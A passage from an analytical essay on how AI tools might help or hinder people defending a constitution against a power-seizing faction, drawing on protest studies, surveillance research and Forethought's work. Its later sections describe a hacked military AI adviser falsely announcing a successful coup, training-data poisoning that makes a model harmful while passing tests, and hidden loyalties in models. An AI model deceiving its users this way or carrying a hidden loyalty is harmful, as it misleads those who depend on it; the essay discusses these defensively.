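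VK spread early among people who had studied at the same university as its founder, Pavel Durov, and then to the cities they came from. The three economists therefore compared cities that had sent students to that university in Durov's years with cities that had sent them several years earlier or later. Comparing cities with many and few VK users could have misled them, because politically active cities might have attracted more of both users and protesters.

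A study of VK, a Russian social network, found that a 10% increase in its reach made a protest 4.6% more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. VK seems to have made it easier for people who were already unhappy to organise. It didn't increase protest by turning people against the government, because support for the government was higher where VK had spread further.

In Russia in 2011, cities where users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. The protests failed to overturn the election result, and Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency the following year. For defenders of a constitution, having several independent AI systems would protect against a single bad adviser, but people find it easier to act together when they all use the same platform. One possible compromise is to let defenders consult different advisers and announce their decisions through one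 channel.

In Nepal, young people used an online platform for a much harder task. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, and four days later large crowds in Kathmandu protested against the ban and corruption. Police killed at least 19 people that day. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned on 9 September, the day protesters set fire to the parliament building. The army took control of the streets, and the protesters had no recognised leader to negotiate with it.

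Thousands of them met on the chat app Discord, on a server with more than 100,000 members. They debated possible interim leaders and voted. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, came first with about 7,700 votes. After talks with the president and the army, she took office as interim prime minister on 12 September.

AI seems to have played little part in that choice. According to accounts from the time, people made it through open discussion and ordinary online polls, with the help of human moderators. Some participants may have consulted chatbots on their own, but there is no good evidence that an AI system mediated between them or counted their views. Nepal therefore shows how quickly a large crowd can settle on a candidate with ordinary software, but not how much AI would add.

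It is also an uncomfortable model for defending a constitution. The protesters had driven out an elected government, and Karki did not sit in parliament, although Nepal's constitution provides for a prime minister drawn from it. The winning vote was less than a tenth of the server's membership, and nobody could be sure that every voter was a citizen or had voted only once. The poll mattered because the president and the army accepted the candidate it suggested.

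## What could cancel the defenders' gains

Nepal's protesters chose their candidate on a server that strangers could join, so officials could have read the discussion and impostors could have voted. A faction attacking a constitution would have strong reasons to spy on the defenders' discussions and send impostors to vote in them, and its AI would be as good as theirs.

The defenders' margin may also be thin. In the threshold example, the faction has a strength of 70%, meaning it falls if at least 70% of the defenders resist. Easier joint action lets the defenders beat any faction with a strength below 80%, so they win by 10 percentage points. The faction can erase this margin by becoming stronger or by making resistance more dangerous, and AI may help it do either.

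### Plotters can use the same tools

Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot a coup. Officers afraid to join a coup alone could use the same conditional pledges that let nervous officials refuse an order together. Singh found that officers mostly join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters would value any private way to convince them that the coup will succeed.

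We might expect such tools to do little for a group that is already united. A mediator would reduce the ten pairs among five conspirators to five links, but that hardly matters to people who already trust one another. For the twelve bodies in the earlier example, it reduced 66 pairs to 12 links. If the faction consisted only of its inner circle, the defenders would gain far more than the faction would.

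But the faction usually needs people outside that circle, and they can be as divided as the defenders. Bolsonaro's circle had a draft decree but lacked the support of two of the three military commanders. A faction often hopes to recruit the same people the defenders are counting on, since a general can join either side until he commits himself. A tool that helps generals reach agreement may therefore help whichever side they are leaning towards.

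The defenders' main advantage is that they can usually recruit in the open. A bar association can publish a pledge to uphold the constitution and lose nothing if the government reads it. Plotters have to recruit in secret, and each person they ask may report them. If they ask 20 officers, each with a 5% chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody does is 36%. Software can hide the names of those who say yes, but a loyal officer who is asked still learns that someone is recruiting.

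Forethought likewise sees little potential for misuse in open forms of facilitation, and it hopes that better coordination will let large groups protect themselves from small ones. Open tools suit party leaders and civic groups, but a tax official whose government dismisses dissenters needs secrecy as much as a plotter does, so she can't use the version that is safest for the country.

Suppliers could allow confidential use and look for plots afterwards. Forethought wants developers to log how people use AI and review the logs, because some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions. But the logs would also show which officials had asked how to refuse an order. If the faction controls the reviewers, or can force the supplier to hand over the logs, it could use them to identify and dismiss those officials.

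AI could also search a constitution for weaknesses and suggest repairs. With equal access, both sides would find the same weakness at about the same time. A governing faction could exploit it the next day, while the defenders might need a two-thirds vote in parliament to fix it. Forethought thinks such a tool could be very beneficial if everyone has it. That seems right for a club that can change its rules at the next meeting, but more doubtful for a country whose constitution is hard to amend.

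A large divided group probably gains more from coordination tools than a small united one. In the threshold example, the defenders still win if the tools add less than 0.10 to the faction's strength. Nobody has measured how much the tools would add, and the amount probably depends on how many outsiders the faction needs.

### Surveillance and the danger of resisting

Protesters have traditionally been safer in larger crowds. If the police can arrest 500 people in a day, someone in a crowd of 1,000 has a 50% chance of arrest, and someone in a crowd of 50,000 has a 1% chance. Each newcomer makes the others safer, which is one reason crowds can grow so quickly. Facial recognition weakens this protection, because the police can film everyone, identify them later, and punish them over the following months. Joining a large crowd may then be as dangerous as joining a small one.

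The best evidence that this deters people comes from China and involves AI much older than today's. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined reports of local unrest since the early 2010s with records of what local police bought. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

It was harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because police bought more AI where unrest was already likely. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. In a district with an average stock of police AI, weather that favoured protest raised unrest by 0.92 on their scale. In a district with a much larger stock (one standard deviation above average), the same weather raised it by 0.69, about a quarter less. AI bought by other parts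 of local government made no such difference.

The estimate is imprecise, and it passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance in only two of the four versions the researchers report. When they counted cameras and AI together, the reduction was about 60% and passed the test in all four. They also say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. These were local disputes in an authoritarian state, so we can't use the figures to estimate how many people would stay at home during a constitutional crisis in a democracy.

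However, democracies own similar equipment. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for surveillance and policing in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In democracies as well as autocracies, it finds features that help authoritarian rule, including pooled government records and human checks that staff didn't carry out properly. Six chosen cases can't show how common these features are, but a faction that takes over a government also gets the cameras and databases its lawful predecessors bought.

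People can learn to protect themselves from surveillance. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a paper on Ugandans opposing an oil pipeline, cites research showing that members of a group are more visible to the state but also learn from one another how to avoid being watched. Activists in South Africa taught such methods and built networks of mutual support.

Surveillance systems also misidentify people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites high rates of false matches when British police used live facial recognition, and the arrest of a Black man in the United States because of a false match. Deterrence depends on how much more dangerous it is to protest than to stay at home. A system that often punishes the wrong people makes staying at home less safe, so it may deter protest less than an accurate one.

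Surveillance also matters little to defenders who act in public, like the lawmakers who went to the Assembly in Seoul. Ordinary citizens and junior officials are most at risk, because a government can punish them one at a time without much publicity. In the threshold example, the defenders lose again if surveillance raises the cost of resisting from 0.20 to above 0.30.

### False allies

Another way to interfere is to pose as one of the defenders. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal in varied styles, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these personas. They could join a community, gain followers and gradually change what its members think other people believe.

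Fake personas are especially harmful to people with a coordination problem, who need to know how many others will act. The personas could persuade them that hardly anyone objects to a decree. They could also exaggerate the opposition, so that the few real people who turn up find themselves alone.

A few impostors can defeat a conditional pledge. In the earlier example, eight of ten officials could refuse an order together, and two of those eight were willing to act if as few as four people refused. Suppose those two are false personas. The system counts eight names and publishes them, but only six real people are there to refuse. Three of the six needed at least seven or eight people to refuse, so they back out. The other three needed at least five or six, so they back out too. Nobody refuses, and the faction now has the names of six officials who were ready to.

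Past campaigns give some reason to doubt how well this would work on the public. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the material in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI removes the limits of cost and speed on human operators, but they present much of the harm as a projection. Kunst and colleagues cite leaked documents from a Chinese company, GoLaxy, about campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and during Taiwan's 2024 election, but these are evidence only that the campaigns were attempted.

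Checking identities is the obvious defence against false personas, and it may be enough for a pledge among ten officials. It is harder for a mass movement. Millions of people have no identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and a real-name rule would expose dissidents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove that they are real and then post anonymously. This would keep out many false personas, but members would have to trust whoever checked them.

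The defenders could also run their own personas. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that this would restore the balance, because online platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, and people with good intentions can't use deception as freely. Lying would also hurt the defenders in practice, because they need to be able to trust one another's promises.

Platforms can look for accounts that act together in unlikely ways, but real movements act together too. If a civic group gives its members AI-written posts to adapt, as some campaign apps already do, a detector may flag the members as fakes, and a government would readily repeat the accusation. People who run fake accounts may even want some of them to be discovered, because anyone who has met a few will start to doubt real accounts.

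False personas are least dangerous among people who know one another. A party leader can call a general, and the two can agree on a way to verify each other's identity. They would therefore do more damage to a movement of strangers than to the few people whose cooperation a coup requires.

### A captured adviser

A faction that controlled the defenders' shared adviser could deceive them through it, without false personas. Forethought describes a scenario in which several companies supply AI advisers to a military, but most personnel use the best one. A few officers with access to advanced hacking tools break into that adviser and have it tell everyone at the same moment that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy the main government buildings, and nobody in the armed forces seriously resists.

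The scenario reverses the example of the two commanders, who could both safely refuse an order because a trusted adviser had told them to act together. Seizing a radio station used to serve the same purpose, but listeners all hear the same words and can judge the speaker, whereas an adviser can answer each officer's doubts separately.

Suppose the army commander thinks there is an 80% chance that the air force will refuse to join a coup, so he is ready to refuse too. The adviser then tells him that the air force has joined. He thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has captured the adviser, in which case it would tell him this whether or not it was true. Once he takes the message into account, his estimate falls to about 17%, below the 60% he needs to refuse himself.

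The real chance is probably lower still. If someone has captured the adviser, the air force commander has heard the same lie about him, and she may have given up. So even if he sees through the message, he has reason to stay silent unless he knows she has seen through it too.

A faction might also influence an adviser slowly, through the text developers train it on. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them. Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced just 0.001% of a medical model's training text with misinformation. The model gave measurably more harmful answers but still passed the standard tests. This falls far short of making a model misjudge a constitutional crisis, and nobody has shown that a faction could do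 that reliably.

Several independent advisers would give some protection if the defenders agreed beforehand how to combine their advice. Suppose there are three advisers, each with a 10% chance of capture. If the defenders act only when all three tell them to, a faction can block them by capturing any one, and the chance of that is 27%. If the defenders instead follow any two that agree, they still have a common signal, but the faction must capture at least two advisers, and the chance of that is under 3%.

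The calculation assumes that capturing one adviser doesn't make it easier to capture another. Forethought warns that several suppliers may all have built their products with AI from one developer. If that developer's system has a hidden loyalty, all three advisers may share it, which would remove the protection.

Defenders can also ask an adviser for proof. If the air force commander signs a short statement with a cryptographic key, the army commander can check the signature himself, and a captured adviser can't forge it. The adviser could still hide or delay the statement, so the commanders would need a second way to reach each other.

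### Is the executive ahead?

The defenders gain nothing from AI tools they haven't adopted. There is only weak evidence for the common assumption that the executive adopts these tools faster than they do. The American government's inventory of AI uses covers the executive branch, but nobody seems to have made a comparable count for Congress, the courts or newsrooms.

Courts have reasons to be careful with AI. In October 2025 two American federal judges told a senator that they had withdrawn orders containing serious errors, which their staff had used AI to draft. An invented quotation can do more damage to a court's authority than to a campaign office. Journalists and opposition parties, however, can subscribe to a commercial model immediately, while a ministry may need months to procure one.

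Sania and colleagues support a narrower claim with their finding that central AI systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Where many bodies share a system, it can be unclear who is responsible for it. Either way, a legislature with equally good AI may still not know what the executive can already do.

Even if all bodies adopt AI at the same rate, the defenders must all adopt the same coordination tool before it can help them work together. If each of five bodies independently has a 60% chance of adopting a particular tool by next year, the chance that all five do is only 8%. A president, by contrast, can order several agencies to use the same one.

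The defenders can make joint use of AI easier by starting small. Two parties could use an AI mediator for budget talks, where a mistake would do limited harm, and others could join once they had seen it work. Even so, the defenders may have equal access to AI advice several years before they can use it well together.

### What advice can't supply

Some limits would remain even if every tool worked perfectly. An AI adviser can't give a court soldiers or make a legislator want his own party to lose. It can tell an officer that the law protects her if she refuses an order, but she still has to face the people who gave the order.

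Refusals and strikes also depend on the government needing people's work, and Forethought warns that both may lose their force when AI does that work instead. Suppose a government relies on 1,000 equally productive officials and falls if 30% of their work stops. Also suppose that AI controlled by the faction then takes over part of the work.

| Share of the work done by AI | Officials left | Share of them who must refuse |
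|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30% |
| 50% | 500 | 60% |
| 65% | 350 | 86% |
| 75% | 250 | More than all of them |

Once AI does more than 70% of the work, the officials can't bring the government down even if they all refuse. When the cost of resisting is 0.20, they can count on success only if fewer than 80% of them are needed, and the share needed reaches 80% when AI does about 63% of the work. Between about 63% and 70%, the officials could still win together but probably wouldn't try.

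There are already small signs of this kind of substitution in Chinese police forces, though the forces are far from automated. Beraja and colleagues found that they hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

The table assumes that every official matters equally, which may be too pessimistic. A few engineers who keep the power grid or the data centres running could have more leverage than thousands of clerks. But a faction would know who they were and could try to buy their loyalty or replace them beforehand.

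AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens' taxes as well as their work. Forethought compares AI with oil, because governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. If a government could raise most of its income from a few AI companies, a tax strike or a general strike would hurt it much less. The companies would gain leverage over the government instead, and they might not use that leverage to defend the constitution.

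### What might help

One remedy for unequal use is to give every branch of government access to strong AI. Forethought also wants developers to tell legislators from all the major parties what their systems can do, who is using them and how much computing power those users have. This could reveal an advantage that nobody outside the executive knew about. But a branch that has access may not use it. A legislature controlled by the president's party may have an excellent AI adviser and never ask it a question that might embarrass the president, so the opposition needs its own access.

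Buying from several suppliers protects against capture, as the example of the three advisers showed. Forethought suggests that systems from different developers should also monitor one another in the most dangerous settings. Apart from the systems' shared origins, the main difficulty is that users prefer the best product. In Forethought's scenario, the armed forces could choose between advisers, and most people chose the same one. Officers would have to consult a second adviser even when they thought the first was better, and practise doing so.

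Training AI to follow the law deals with two obstacles. Plotters would get less help from AI, and AI systems that replaced soldiers or officials could refuse unlawful orders, as people sometimes do. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

It is much less clear what such a system should do when authorities disagree about the law. In Peru in 1992, Fujimori and San Román both claimed to be president. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases and finds a danger in each:

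- If AI follows what the authors of its rules intended, the authors gain enormous power.
- If it always obeys a court or committee, that body could use it to stage a coup. Today people would ignore a supreme court that claimed to run the government, and an obedient machine would not.
- If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole that nobody anticipated.

Its strongest recommendation is to test the rules on a vast number of difficult cases in advance. Simple prohibitions would help too, because everyone can see where the line is, as they can with the date a president's term ends. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that no single person should control many of them.

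Law-following AI would not have stopped Fidesz, which passed most of its measures through parliament with a proper majority.

A leader might also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. An American dispute in February 2026 supports only part of this reply. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic kept its terms, but a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another.

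The defenders can counter the faction's speed by agreeing plans in advance. If they have already settled what counts as a breach, who will do what in the first few hours and how they will recognise a genuine message, they don't need 24 days of talks when a breach occurs. They can also decide in advance what to do if their advisers contradict one another. Forethought gives little detail on such plans, but it does explain why rivals might agree to them. While nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have an interest in making a seizure hard.

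The same uncertainty causes the main weakness of such plans, because some of the people who help write a plan may later join a faction. They will know the plan's trigger and can stay just short of it, which is easy for a government that moves in small steps. A vague trigger would catch more of those steps, but it would also let an opposition use the plan against a lawful government it disliked.

Plans therefore seem most useful against a sudden seizure of power, and they should allow for people who change sides or can't get to where they're needed. In South Korea, lifting martial law required the votes of 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, and 190 reached the chamber.
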